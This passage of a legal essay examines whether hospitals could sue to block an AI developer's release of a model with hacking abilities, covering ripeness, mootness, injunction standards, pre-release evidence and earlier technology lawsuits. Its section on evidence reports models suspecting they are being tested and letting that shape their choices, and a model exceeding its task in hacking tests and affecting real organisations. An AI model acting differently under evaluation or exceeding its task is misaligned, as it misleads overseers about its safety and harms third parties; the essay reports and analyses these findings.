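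The Court's recent decision in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* gives the hospitals some support. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded donor information from a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, and he argued that the group could not sue because he might still narrow the demand or fail to enforce it in court. According to *SCOTUS Gives Takings Ripeness Hints in First Amendment Opinion* (2026), a post on a property-law blog, the justices answered that he had "committed to a position" when he issued the demand. A developer that announces a release date has arguably done the same. But the demand was already injuring the pregnancy centres by discouraging donors, while the hospitals would have to rely on a future harm or on the cost of preparing for it.

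Ripeness should be easiest to show on the day before release, when hardly anything is still contingent, but the judge then has only a few hours to understand the evidence. A temporary restraining order could delay the release for a couple of weeks while both sides prepare. However, if the hospitals have known about the test results for 29 days, the developer will ask why they waited, and judges often hold such a delay against a plaintiff who claims to face an emergency.

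The dispute is ripe a month after release, though the evidence may not be much better. At five additional intrusions a year, the first would come after about ten weeks on average, so there may well have been none yet. By then, researchers will have tested the model, and the hospitals may know whether criminals are using it. This evidence could persuade a judge to order an online service withdrawn, but it would come too late to withdraw published weights.

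### Too early, then too late

The hospitals had 30 days only because the developer told them in advance. Developers often announce a model on the day they release it. Outsiders may then have no chance to prevent the release in court, because their claim is speculative until the weights are public.

The pregnancy centres faced a legal version of this trap. *Prudence or Abdication?* (Edmonds, 2025) describes how a federal trial judge twice dismissed their suit as premature because no state court had yet ordered them to hand over the donors' names. The judge acknowledged that such a challenge would "seldom if ever be ripe", because once a state court had ruled on the constitutional questions, its ruling would probably bar a federal suit. The law firm Troutman describes the same dilemma for anyone who receives a state subpoena. The Supreme Court removed this obstacle for the centres in April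 2026 by finding that they had been injured as soon as the demand arrived.

If the hospitals sue after publication, they may lack standing, because standing requires that a court order be likely to remedy the injury, and by then it may not be. If they sue earlier and the developer publishes while the case is pending, the court must decide whether the case is moot.

The case is not moot if the court can still provide some remedy. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the tax authorities obtained tape recordings while the church was appealing the order to hand them over. The Supreme Court held that the appeal could continue because a judge could still provide a partial remedy by ordering the government to return or destroy its copies. That remedy was available because the government, which held the copies, was a party to the case. People who have downloaded model weights are not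 parties, and the hospitals could not name most of them. A court could still order the developer to stop distributing the model or to withhold an improved version. The hospitals should ask for this from the beginning, since even a partial remedy can keep the case from becoming moot.

Courts also make an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The plaintiff must show that the challenged conduct ends too quickly for a court to finish reviewing it, and that the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. Pregnancy and elections are standard examples. The hospitals could easily meet the first requirement. The Court held in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) that two years was too short to litigate a government contract, and *Hunt* took 134 days just to reach a dismissal.

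Showing that the conduct will recur is harder. The developer will probably release another model, but it would argue that the next one will have different abilities and safeguards. In *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), which concerned limits on political advertising, the Court did not require the facts to repeat in every detail. The hospitals would therefore do best to challenge a practice that is likely to continue, such as publishing weights without an outside test for hacking ability, rather than one model's score.

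Even then, the exception would give them only a ruling that applies to future disputes. It does not help a plaintiff who lacked standing when the suit began, so a hospital that wants to use the exception has to sue before the weights are released.

### Should judges be free to wait?

Courts have sensible reasons for making plaintiffs wait. Federal judges have declined to give advisory opinions since 1793, when the justices refused to answer legal questions from George Washington's government about the war in Europe. Waiting also respects the separation of powers, since it lets an agency finish the job Congress gave it before a judge steps in. And it should reduce mistakes. In *Ohio Forestry*, the appeals judges disagreed about whether the Forest Service was generally biased towards clearcutting. Breyer thought that a dispute over a real site might have led them either to prove the bias from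 the record or to drop the idea.

Only some of these reasons apply to the hospitals. There is no agency to interrupt, and a release with a fixed date is hardly abstract. The risk of error is serious, because a judge with little time and disputed test results could easily block a useful, harmless model. But Breyer's argument for waiting assumed that the Sierra Club could sue later and still save the trees, and that assumption fails for published weights.

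Some lawyers want to narrow the ripeness doctrine. Article III requires a real and sufficiently developed dispute, and judges cannot waive this. The rest of the doctrine is "prudential", meaning that judges created it and can use it to postpone a case that the Constitution allows them to hear. Edmonds argues that judges should give up this second part. He says that federal courts have a duty to decide the cases Congress has assigned to them, and that a judge who postpones a case for convenience is in effect rewriting the statute. He also objects that postponement can destroy a claim, as it nearly did for the pregnancy centres.

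The Supreme Court has been moving toward his view. In *Susan B. Anthony List* it said that dismissing a case on prudential grounds was in some tension with the courts' "virtually unflagging" duty to decide cases, though it did not settle the question. In 2019, in *Knick v. Township of Scott*, it overturned a rule that made property owners go to state court before bringing a federal claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson of the appeals court in Washington wrote in 2025 that ripeness was "a solution in search of a problem", because standing already covered the constitutional part of ripeness.

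How far *First Choice* took this is unclear. McDonnell (2026) argues in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the Court implicitly abandoned prudential ripeness by treating the whole question as one of standing. This seems too strong, because the opinion doesn't discuss the prudential doctrine. McDonnell also works for Americans United for Life, which filed a brief supporting the centres. Edmonds also took a side by co-signing the *Amicus Brief of the Robertson Center for Constitutional Law* (2025), which asked the Court to drop the doctrine.

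The main objection to dropping it is that other rules have the same foundation. Katherine Mims Crocker, a law professor whom Edmonds quotes, warns that an attack on prudential principles could destabilise much of the law on when federal courts may act, including the rules that make them stay out of some state proceedings. Edmonds is willing to accept this. His historical argument is also narrower than his conclusion. It rests on an 1871 civil rights law that Congress passed because Southern state courts were failing to protect Black citizens and their allies. That law covers suits over the conduct of state officials, so the argument does not help a hospital suing a private company.

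For the hospitals, the reform would matter mainly in the last 30 days before release. During training, Article III alone would defeat their suit. Once the release was imminent, a judge would have to hear the case and could not dismiss it to wait for better evidence. But injunctions are always discretionary, so the judge could still refuse one because the evidence was too weak.

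## Why do courts want a specific case and a record of facts?

A judge can accept that the hospitals have standing and that their case is ripe, but still refuse to stop the release because the hospitals lack evidence. Courts prefer to decide one dispute at a time, on facts the parties have proved. They insist on this most when someone asks them to strike down a whole law or government policy.

### The whole law or one use of it

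A facial challenge is a claim that a law or official policy is invalid in general, while an as-applied challenge is a claim that it is invalid in the plaintiff's own case. Suppose a city bans shop signs more than a metre wide. A shopkeeper could argue that no city may have such a ban, or only that this city may not use it against the election banner in her window. She needs evidence about only one banner for the narrower argument, but if she wins, the ban stays in force for other signs. The broader argument requires the judge to consider every sign in the city, but a win ends the ban for everyone.

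The hardest test for a facial challenge comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Salerno* (1987). A federal court had ordered Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro to stay in jail until their trial, under a law that let judges detain defendants they considered dangerous. The two men argued that the law was unconstitutional whomever the government used it against. The Court disagreed, and said that a challenger must show that "no set of circumstances exists" in which the law would be valid. One valid use is therefore enough to save a law. (The law was itself preventive, since it restrained people for what they might do. It survived partly because a judge had to hold a hearing on each defendant and find strong evidence that he was dangerous.)

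Hardly anyone could pass this test if courts applied it literally. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Janklow v. Planned Parenthood* (1996), Justice John Paul Stevens called the "no set of circumstances" line a "rhetorical flourish" that went well beyond the established principle. Michael Dorf, the critic of standing doctrine, had also studied the rule and concluded that it did not describe what the Court does, because the justices had sometimes struck down laws that had some valid uses.

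The Court offered a softer version in *Washington State Grange v. Washington State Republican Party* (2008), under which a facial challenge fails if the law has a "plainly legitimate sweep". Washington's voters had adopted a primary in which candidates could list their preferred party on the ballot. The political parties argued that voters would mistake this for an endorsement. The Court replied that the state had not yet held an election under the system and might design a ballot that would not confuse voters. Four years later, after several elections, an appeals court found that the parties still had no good evidence of confusion.

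A dispute about an unreleased model is similar, because the judge must predict how people will respond to something they have not seen. But Washington could have redesigned its ballot after a bad election, while a developer cannot take back published weights.

Challengers have an easier task in free speech cases. Under the overbreadth doctrine, a court can strike down a whole law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. Courts allow this because people who fear punishment may keep quiet, so the cases that would expose the law's faults never reach a judge. Suppose a law covers 100 kinds of conduct and is unconstitutional for 80 of them. Under *Salerno* the other 20 would save it, but a court applying the overbreadth doctrine would probably strike it down. Judges do not literally count, and some applications matter more than others.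 Developers might use this doctrine against a law that required them to get permission to publish a model, since courts are especially suspicious of permit systems for speech.

### The cases the Supreme Court sent back

Even the easier test requires a lot of evidence. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), trade associations for companies such as Facebook and YouTube challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Trial judges had blocked both laws before the states could enforce them. One appeals court agreed with the platforms and another with Texas. The Supreme Court set aside both appeals rulings and told the lower courts to redo the analysis.

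Justice Elena Kagan explained that a court must first work out everything a law covers, then decide which applications are unconstitutional, and then compare them with the rest. The lawyers had argued almost entirely about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Nobody had established whether the laws also reached Gmail's filtering of email, customer reviews on Etsy, payments between friends on Venmo, or Uber. The record was "underdeveloped", so the justices could not do the comparison themselves.

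The majority nevertheless said that Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing its law against the platforms' main feeds. If Facebook alone had sued over its News Feed, it would have needed much less evidence and might well have won. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, thinks a facial challenge now has to cover every possible as-applied challenge, which it calls "a dizzying burden".

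### Where this reasoning reaches AI

These rules govern attacks on laws and official policies. The hospitals are suing a private developer over a product, so their suit is not a facial challenge, and they do not have to show that the model does harm in every use. Similarly, a carmaker whose brakes fail once in 10,000 stops cannot defend them on the ground that they usually work.

The rules matter when a government agency adopts a general policy of using an AI system. If a state announces that a model will decide which disabled residents get home care, someone who challenges the policy on the first day has to argue that it is unlawful however the state uses the model, before the model has decided anything. A resident who loses care a year later can argue about her own case and show the judge an actual decision.

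A rule that permitted releases would raise the same problem. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a facial challenge to a federal rule that treated some kits of gun parts as firearms, because at least some kits clearly qualified. The dissenting justices doubted that such a strict test should apply to challenges to agency rules. Suppose an agency allowed the release of any model that scored below a set level on a hacking test, and that 50 models qualified, one of which could break into hospitals. The rule would probably survive a facial challenge because the other 49 are harmless. The hospitals would do better to challenge the clearance of the dangerous model, if the agency issues a separate decision for each one. If it does not, they could argue instead that the agency ignored important evidence when it wrote the rule, since that mistake would affect all 50 models.

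The comparison is only an analogy for a general-purpose model, but a judge would probably find it persuasive. People will use the model to write letters, fix software and summarise documents far more often than to attack a hospital, and an order against the release would stop those uses too. Judges consider such losses when they decide whether to grant an injunction, and they try to make the order no broader than the harm requires. For an online service, the hospitals can ask for a narrow order, such as one requiring the developer to block hacking requests. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the judge has to forbid publication or allow every use, so the lawful uses weigh more heavily against the hospitals in the case where a mistake can't be undone.

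### Houston's teachers and Idaho's budgets

Two challenges to government algorithms have succeeded at least in part, both with evidence from people the system had already affected.

The Houston school district rated teachers with private software that estimated, from students' test scores, how much each teacher had contributed. Shortly after adopting it in 2012, the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News. The software company treated its algorithms as trade secrets, so teachers could not tell whether an error had lowered their scores. Their union sued. In an *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected several of the union's claims but allowed one to continue, based on due process, the constitutional right to a fair chance to contest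 a government decision of this kind. He reasoned that if a public body fires people based on scores they cannot check, the remedy is to end the policy rather than force the company to reveal its code. The district then settled, agreeing to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 toward the union's legal costs, according to AFT, the national teachers' union.

The teachers were challenging a general policy, and they got this far because the policy's flaw was the same for all of them. Their case seems the best model for challenging a government AI system before anyone uses it. A court usually has to wait for results to learn whether a system is accurate, but the contract and the agency's procedures may show on the first day whether people will be able to see and contest the system's decisions.

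Idaho used a formula to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Some of them sued in 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, complaining that the state had cut their budgets by as much as 42% without explanation, Courthouse News reported. The state called the formula a trade secret, but the lawsuit forced the state to disclose it early on, according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs. Richard Eppink, the group's legal director, later said that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records as faulty before deriving the formula from the rest.

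The judge halted the cuts in 2014, restoring an estimated $16 million in assistance (ACLU of Idaho, *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, 2014). Two years later he held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" (ACLU of Idaho, *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*). The state agreed to build a fairer system by 2020, but it missed that date and a final deadline in 2022 (ACLU of Idaho, *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025). In 2024 the court appointed an outside expert to speed up the process.

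These cases give the hospitals only limited help, because a private developer, unlike a government, doesn't owe them due process. The Idaho plaintiffs also waited about two years for an injunction. The wait was hard on people who had lost care, but the state could still restore their budgets.

### What evidence exists before release

Before an AI system is released, the evidence about it consists mostly of tests. Developers describe their tests and publish many of the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the same model with stricter and looser safeguards) covers topics including weapons knowledge, hacking and the model's own conduct. Anthropic says the model has the strongest hacking abilities of any it has released. The company also says it has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment,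 meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, from very low to low.

Hospitals could quote such statements in court, but a card seldom covers a particular hospital's software. Developers also tend to publish the card when they release the model, and California's SB 53 doesn't require it any sooner.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same structure. It supports the claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely with four narrower claims, two of which are only that something is "somewhat unlikely". It also lists limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might notice tests more often, than the company believes. A plaintiff's lawyer would find this structure useful because it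 shows which steps the conclusion depends on.

Outside assessors can check a developer's account, within limits. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not find the limit of the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It completed its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026 and published them on 9 November, 47 days later. Anthropic could edit the text, though METR approved the final version.

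Assessors now have more access to AI companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a METR team working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and OpenAI also took on embedded assessors late in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is fair for hacking tests, since a full account of how a model breaks into a scheduling program would show criminals how to do it.

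But the public still sees little of what the assessors see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could give its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered.

Details missing from a public report can change how readers understand it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in the private version it put the central estimate just under double and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR was also investigating how far AI can speed up AI research, but nobody had asked it to estimate the risk to a hospital.

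Government tests are the other main source of evidence, but a developer can skip them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Tests can also produce evidence of actual harm. In nine of 43 runs of an AISI hacking test, Mythos 5 went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

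### When the model suspects a test

Another problem is that models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to an account of the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test.

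The 96% figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in those runs. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring that. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the same post, cheema criticises the company for not saying how the behaviour changed or by how much. Without that information, a judge cannot tell whether the tests make the model look safer than it is.

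The hospitals fear that criminals will use the model's hacking skills. A model cannot fake a skill it lacks, so a successful break-in during a test is good evidence even if the model suspected it was being tested. A failed attempt proves less, because the model might have held back, but that doubt does not help the hospitals much, because they have to prove the danger. If the judge decides that the tests show little in either direction, the developer wins.

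### Getting the evidence in time

The developer has the detailed results, and its assessors hold some of them under confidentiality terms. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. In federal court, discovery normally starts only after the parties have met to plan the case, which can take weeks or months. The Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that a plaintiff cannot get discovery if the complaint lacks enough facts to make the claim plausible. So the hospitals need some evidence of the danger before they can demand the rest from the developer.

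A federal rule allows sworn testimony before a lawsuit is filed, but mainly to preserve evidence that might be lost, and judges do not let people use it to find out whether they have a case. Texas courts, by contrast, can order testimony so that someone can investigate a possible claim.

The hospitals could also use the Freedom of Information Act to request any test results a US agency holds. The agency would have 20 working days, or about 28 calendar days, to respond, so an answer on the deadline would arrive about two days before the release. The agency would probably refuse, because the Act exempts confidential business information.

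The plaintiffs' best chance is probably to sue with whatever facts they have, request a preliminary injunction, and ask the judge to order early discovery of a few specific documents, such as the results that mention hospital software. Judges can order early discovery for good reason, such as an approaching release. They can also let only the lawyers and expert witnesses see the results, which addresses most of the developer's worries about secrecy. When deciding on a preliminary injunction, judges usually consider evidence that they might exclude at trial, such as second-hand reports.

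To get that far, the hospitals could produce some evidence themselves by hiring security specialists to attack a copy of the scheduling program, on an isolated computer, with the developer's current model. If that model nearly succeeds, it is plausible that a stronger one will. The developer's safeguards might block the attempt, but some companies give vetted organisations access to a less restricted version, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1. A hospital's security team could apply for that access.

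## How have courts handled earlier attempts to stop a risky technology?

If the hospitals reach a hearing with some evidence, the judge must decide whether to stop the release, and would look at what other judges did when people feared a technology that had not yet hurt anyone. The four closest American disputes were over a particle collider, engineered bacteria, engineered alfalfa and nuclear power plants. None of these disputes stopped the technology for good, though two of the lawsuits each helped delay one for years.

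### A machine that might destroy the Earth

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in March 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets on the French-Swiss border where physicists smash subatomic particles together. They described three ways the collisions might destroy the Earth, the best known being that a microscopic black hole would form and swallow the planet. CERN, the European laboratory that owns the collider, denied that they had properly served it with the lawsuit. That left the American government, which had helped pay for the collider, as the defendant. Sancho and Wagner argued that it should first have written an environmental impact statement, which federal law requires before "major Federal actions" that would significantly affect the environment.

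In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the federal district court in Hawaii dismissed a suit over CERN's Large Hadron Collider. She concluded that the collider was not a major federal action because the United States had paid only $531 million, about 9% of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She did not rule on whether the collider was dangerous. She acknowledged that scientists disagreed and that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but thought it should be resolved through politics.

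Wagner appealed and lost again in August 2010. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints the short ruling in full. The appeals judges held that he had no standing because he had shown only a speculative fear, the American government had not caused the danger, and an order against it would not bind CERN. The collider was already running by then, having first circulated a beam of particles 16 days before Gillmor's ruling.

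Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, reports that legal challenges to the Large Hadron Collider also failed in Europe. CERN's treaties protect it from lawsuits in Swiss and French courts. Opponents sued to make the German government use its CERN membership to oppose running the collider at full power, but they lost. The European Court of Human Rights refused to intervene in a brief email that gave no reasons.

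A suit against an American AI developer would avoid the worst of these problems, because the plaintiffs could sue the company that controls the release and a court order would bind it. They would still face a difficulty that Johnson, a law professor, considers more basic. He writes that a court would readily have stopped the collider if some authority had set binding safety standards for accelerators and CERN had broken one. Without such a standard, a plaintiff has to ask a judge to forbid carelessness that may never injure anyone. American courts seldom do that outside a few settings, such as protection from domestic violence, partly because people who want safety usually go to regulators or the police.

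Johnson also thought a judge deciding whether the collider was safe should ask how new the theory was, how easily mistakes could have slipped into the work, and whether groupthink or self-interest might have affected the scientists. He did not think the judge should try to check the physics. The history of the safety assurances worried him. In 1999, after press questions about an older collider near New York, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) also recounts. Two years later, theorists found that the new collider might. CERN then relied on the theory that any such black hole would evaporate, until a respected physicist questioned that theory in 2004. By 2008 the safety argument rested partly on observations of dense stars that dangerous black holes should already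 have destroyed.

Johnson's approach would have counted against the collider, which has since run for years without doing harm. Scientists who keep revising an argument may simply be improving it. But his questions suit AI quite well, because a judge who cannot follow how a model works can still ask why a developer raised its own estimate of a risk, or who paid the people who checked the tests.

The hospitals also have an advantage over Wagner, because they can test whether their fear is justified on an isolated copy of their software, while nobody could test the black-hole theory without running the collider. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years, but a new AI model has no comparable track record.

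### Bacteria that prevent frost

In 1984, plaintiffs stopped what would have been the first deliberate release of genetically engineered organisms into the open. Two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to apply bacteria to crops after altering the bacteria so they would not trigger frost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency that funds and oversees medical research, had banned such releases in 1976 and begun to allow exceptions in 1978. Its advisory committee first backed the experiment by seven votes to five, with two abstentions, then approved it unanimously after the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one.

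Three environmental groups and two individuals sued to stop a test of genetically engineered bacteria. A trial judge halted the test on 18 May 1984, a week before it was due to start, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had identified the spread of engineered organisms as a hazard in the 1970s. Yet the record of its review dealt with the subject in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' application, saying that few live bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. The agency had not considered what the bacteria that did travel might do.

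So the plaintiffs had to show only that the agency had ignored a danger it already knew about, which they could do from the agency's own files. They did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous. The court could also bind the university, because it took federal money on the condition that it got NIH approval for such tests, and an unlawful approval did not meet that condition.

The trial judge had also barred the NIH from approving any other release of this kind, but the appeals court lifted that wider ban. It thought a study of the whole field would be useful and told the NIH to at least consider one, but would not require it as long as the agency properly reviewed each experiment.

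Kimball (1985), in *Deliberate Release of Genetically Altered Frost Inhibiting Bacteria*, noted that the NIH's rules did not bind private laboratories, which received no federal funding and were following the rules voluntarily. AI developers are in roughly the same position today. A developer that skips a government institute's tests has not released its system unlawfully, so a court has no defective approval to set aside.

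George MacKinnon, one of the appeals judges, agreed with the outcome but complained that the Foundation had stayed silent when the NIH invited comments and then held up a vital experiment. He thought it would be "a national catastrophe" if lawsuits crippled genetic engineering. A developer would surely make the same arguments about AI, but the hospitals can weaken the complaint about silence by sending the developer their objections as soon as they learn of the danger.

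The Foundation's later suits went less well. In March 1986 a court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's permit for another test of altered bacteria, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). In a second case of the same name that December, the group wanted the agency to require anyone releasing engineered pesticides to show that they could pay for any damage, a concern similar to one people now have about AI developers. The court held that the group had no standing, according to Environmental Law Reporter. The first approved field test of the altered bacteria went ahead in 1987.

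### A nationwide ban on planting alfalfa

In 2007 another trial judge imposed a wide ban, and the dispute, *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms*, reached the Supreme Court. The Department of Agriculture had not written an impact statement before approving an alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive weedkiller. Growers who feared cross-pollination persuaded the judge that this was unlawful. He cancelled the approval and banned nearly all new planting nationwide until the department had written a statement. He let about 3,000 farmers keep the crops they had already planted on some 220,000 acres.

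The Supreme Court agreed in 2010 that the growers had standing, but it threw out the ban by seven votes to one. Planting the seed without approval was already illegal, so the ban mainly stopped the department from allowing limited planting in the meantime. The justices thought the department might allow planting only far from the growers' fields, where it would not harm them. If the department allowed more than that, the growers could sue again.

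The justices also told lower courts not to assume that a missing environmental review normally justifies an injunction. In *Heckler* the appeals court had treated the lack of a proper review as an irreparable injury in itself. After *Monsanto*, a plaintiff has to meet all the usual requirements for an injunction.

The growers nevertheless won a long delay. The department finished its statement in December 2010 and approved the alfalfa without restrictions the next month, nearly four years after the judge cancelled the first approval. Most of that delay came from the cancellation, which the Supreme Court left in place because nobody had appealed it. The hospitals have no approval to cancel, so they must rely on an injunction, and they should ask for no more than they need. A judge is more likely to delay the release until the hospitals have replaced the scheduling program than to ban the model.

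### Likely harm and enormous harm

The usual requirements for a preliminary injunction come from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which an environmental group said that noise from the Navy's sonar training off southern California injured whales. The lower courts had restricted the sonar, requiring only a "possibility" of irreparable harm because the group had a strong legal case. The Supreme Court called that too lenient. It held that plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. It added that the Navy's need for realistic training would have outweighed the harm anyway.

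"Likely" is an awkward standard for a small chance of severe harm. A hospital with a 25% risk of an intrusion this year will probably not suffer one. But at least one of the 20 exposed hospitals almost certainly will, because the chance that they all escape is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, if the intrusions are independent. The association should therefore argue that harm to its members is likely, though *Summers* may again be an obstacle. Someone who fears a 1-in-100 chance of a catastrophe that would strike everybody at once cannot make this argument.

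Johnson found an older case that is more favorable to such a plaintiff. In *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), a railway in Kentucky sued a coal company that was removing the underground pillars of coal that held up a mountain above the tracks. Similar numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge refused to stop the company because a landslide would kill someone only if it hit as a train was passing. The appeals court reversed him and said that a court would not "gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But an appeals court decided this case 62 years before the Supreme Court decided *Winter*, which federal judges now have to follow.

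Judge Richard Posner of the federal appeals court in Chicago offered another way to take the size of the harm into account. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a maker of surgical staplers wanted to drop its distributor, and the distributor had won a preliminary injunction that kept the contract alive. Posner upheld it. He reasoned that a judge at this stage may well make a mistake, and should choose whichever mistake is expected to cost less. He put this as a formula, under which the judge grants the injunction if

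P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

Here P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, H(plaintiff) is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and H(defendant) is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it.

Suppose some plaintiffs have only a 5% chance of winning, but the release would cost them $100 billion, while a delay would cost the developer $2 billion. The expected cost of refusing the order is 0.05 × $100 billion, or $5 billion. The expected cost of granting it is 0.95 × $2 billion, or $1.9 billion, so Posner's formula favours the plaintiffs. Any chance above about 2% would be enough. Under *Winter*, the same plaintiffs would lose at once, because they must show that they are likely to win.

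The example assumes that the release would certainly cause the $100 billion loss. If the chance is one in ten, the plaintiffs' expected loss is $10 billion, the left side of the formula falls to $0.5 billion, and the judge should refuse the order. If the plaintiffs have a 5% chance of winning, the order is justified only when the probability of the disaster is above 38%, or above 3.8% for a $1 trillion disaster. Plaintiffs who fear a catastrophe could get an order much more easily under Posner's formula than under *Winter*, but they would not always get one.

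The formula's result also depends on the numbers put into it. Posner did a similar calculation for the older collider near New York. He put its benefits at $2.1 billion, its costs at $1.7 billion, and the chance that it would end human life at one in a million over ten years. He valued that loss at $500 trillion, which gives an expected loss of $500 million and a net loss of $100 million for the project. Johnson redid the calculation with benefits of $3 billion and a value of $180 trillion for humanity, which he thought equally defensible, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the experiment fails the test at any probability above zero.

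The hospitals can offer figures that a judge could check. Five intrusions a year at $10 million each come to $50 million. If the hospitals have an even chance of winning, the formula supports any delay that would prevent those intrusions and cost the developer less than $50 million. A pause of a few weeks to replace the scheduling program might qualify, but a year's ban on a leading model would cost the developer far too much. The hospitals should also emphasise the danger to patients, because courts normally assume that damages can repair a purely financial loss.

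Federal courts still disagree about how far a grave threat can make up for a weak legal case. The appeals court that covers California and Hawaii lets plaintiffs raise "serious questions" instead of showing that they will probably win, if they stand to suffer much more than the defendant. But even that court requires them to show that irreparable harm is likely, so a small chance of disaster is not enough.

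### Warm lakes and data centres

In the *Duke Power* case, people living near two nuclear plants got a dispute about catastrophic accidents into court by showing that the plants would warm nearby lakes. Duke Power, an electricity company, was building the plants in the 1970s, one in North Carolina and one in South Carolina. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, limited total liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million, however much damage it did. Two organisations and 40 neighbours asked a court to strike down the limit because it could leave victims without full compensation.

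The plaintiffs who challenged the limit on liability for nuclear accidents could not claim that an accident was imminent. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (1977), a study at the time put the risk of a catastrophic accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. With 63 plants in operation, that is roughly one in 16,000 each year for the whole country. The plaintiffs relied instead on the warming of two lakes they used and on small releases of radiation, and argued that Duke would not have built its plants without the liability limit.

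The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) accepted this argument. The justices also held that the injury did not have to match the legal claim, so people who objected to a warm lake could challenge the limit on compensation for a meltdown. Justice Stevens thought the plaintiffs' chain of reasoning was too fragile to support a lawsuit. The Court nevertheless ruled against the plaintiffs and upheld the limit, partly because Congress had committed to doing whatever was needed if an accident cost more. Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act* (1978) suggested that the decision might matter less for its result than for what the opposite result would have done.

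Data centres use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water, and some run on their own gas turbines, so neighbours can complain about noise and fumes without mentioning AI. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for running turbines without air permits at its data centre in Memphis. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in early July. A week later xAI released Grok 4, a model it had trained there. In August a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning for a huge data centre complex beside the Manassas battlefield because the county had not properly advertised the public hearings.

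These disputes resemble *Duke Power* only in that the neighbours have injuries they can prove. But their legal claims concern only pollution and planning, so the most they can win is cleaner air, a proper permit or a new hearing. To challenge the dangers of AI, they would need to contest a law that both made the data centre possible and affected those dangers. Some people propose a federal limit on AI developers' liability like the one for nuclear power, and that would be the obvious candidate. But companies are already building data centres without such a limit, so it would be hard to argue that a centre depended on it. Since deciding *Duke Power* in 1978, the Supreme Court has also said that plaintiffs need standing for each claim and each remedy they seek.

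Lawsuits over data centres may still slow AI development, since a developer that cannot get enough computing power will train its next model later. They do little about an existing model, because the developer can run it elsewhere or publish the weights. A suit over turbines would not help the hospitals, because their 30 days began after training had finished.

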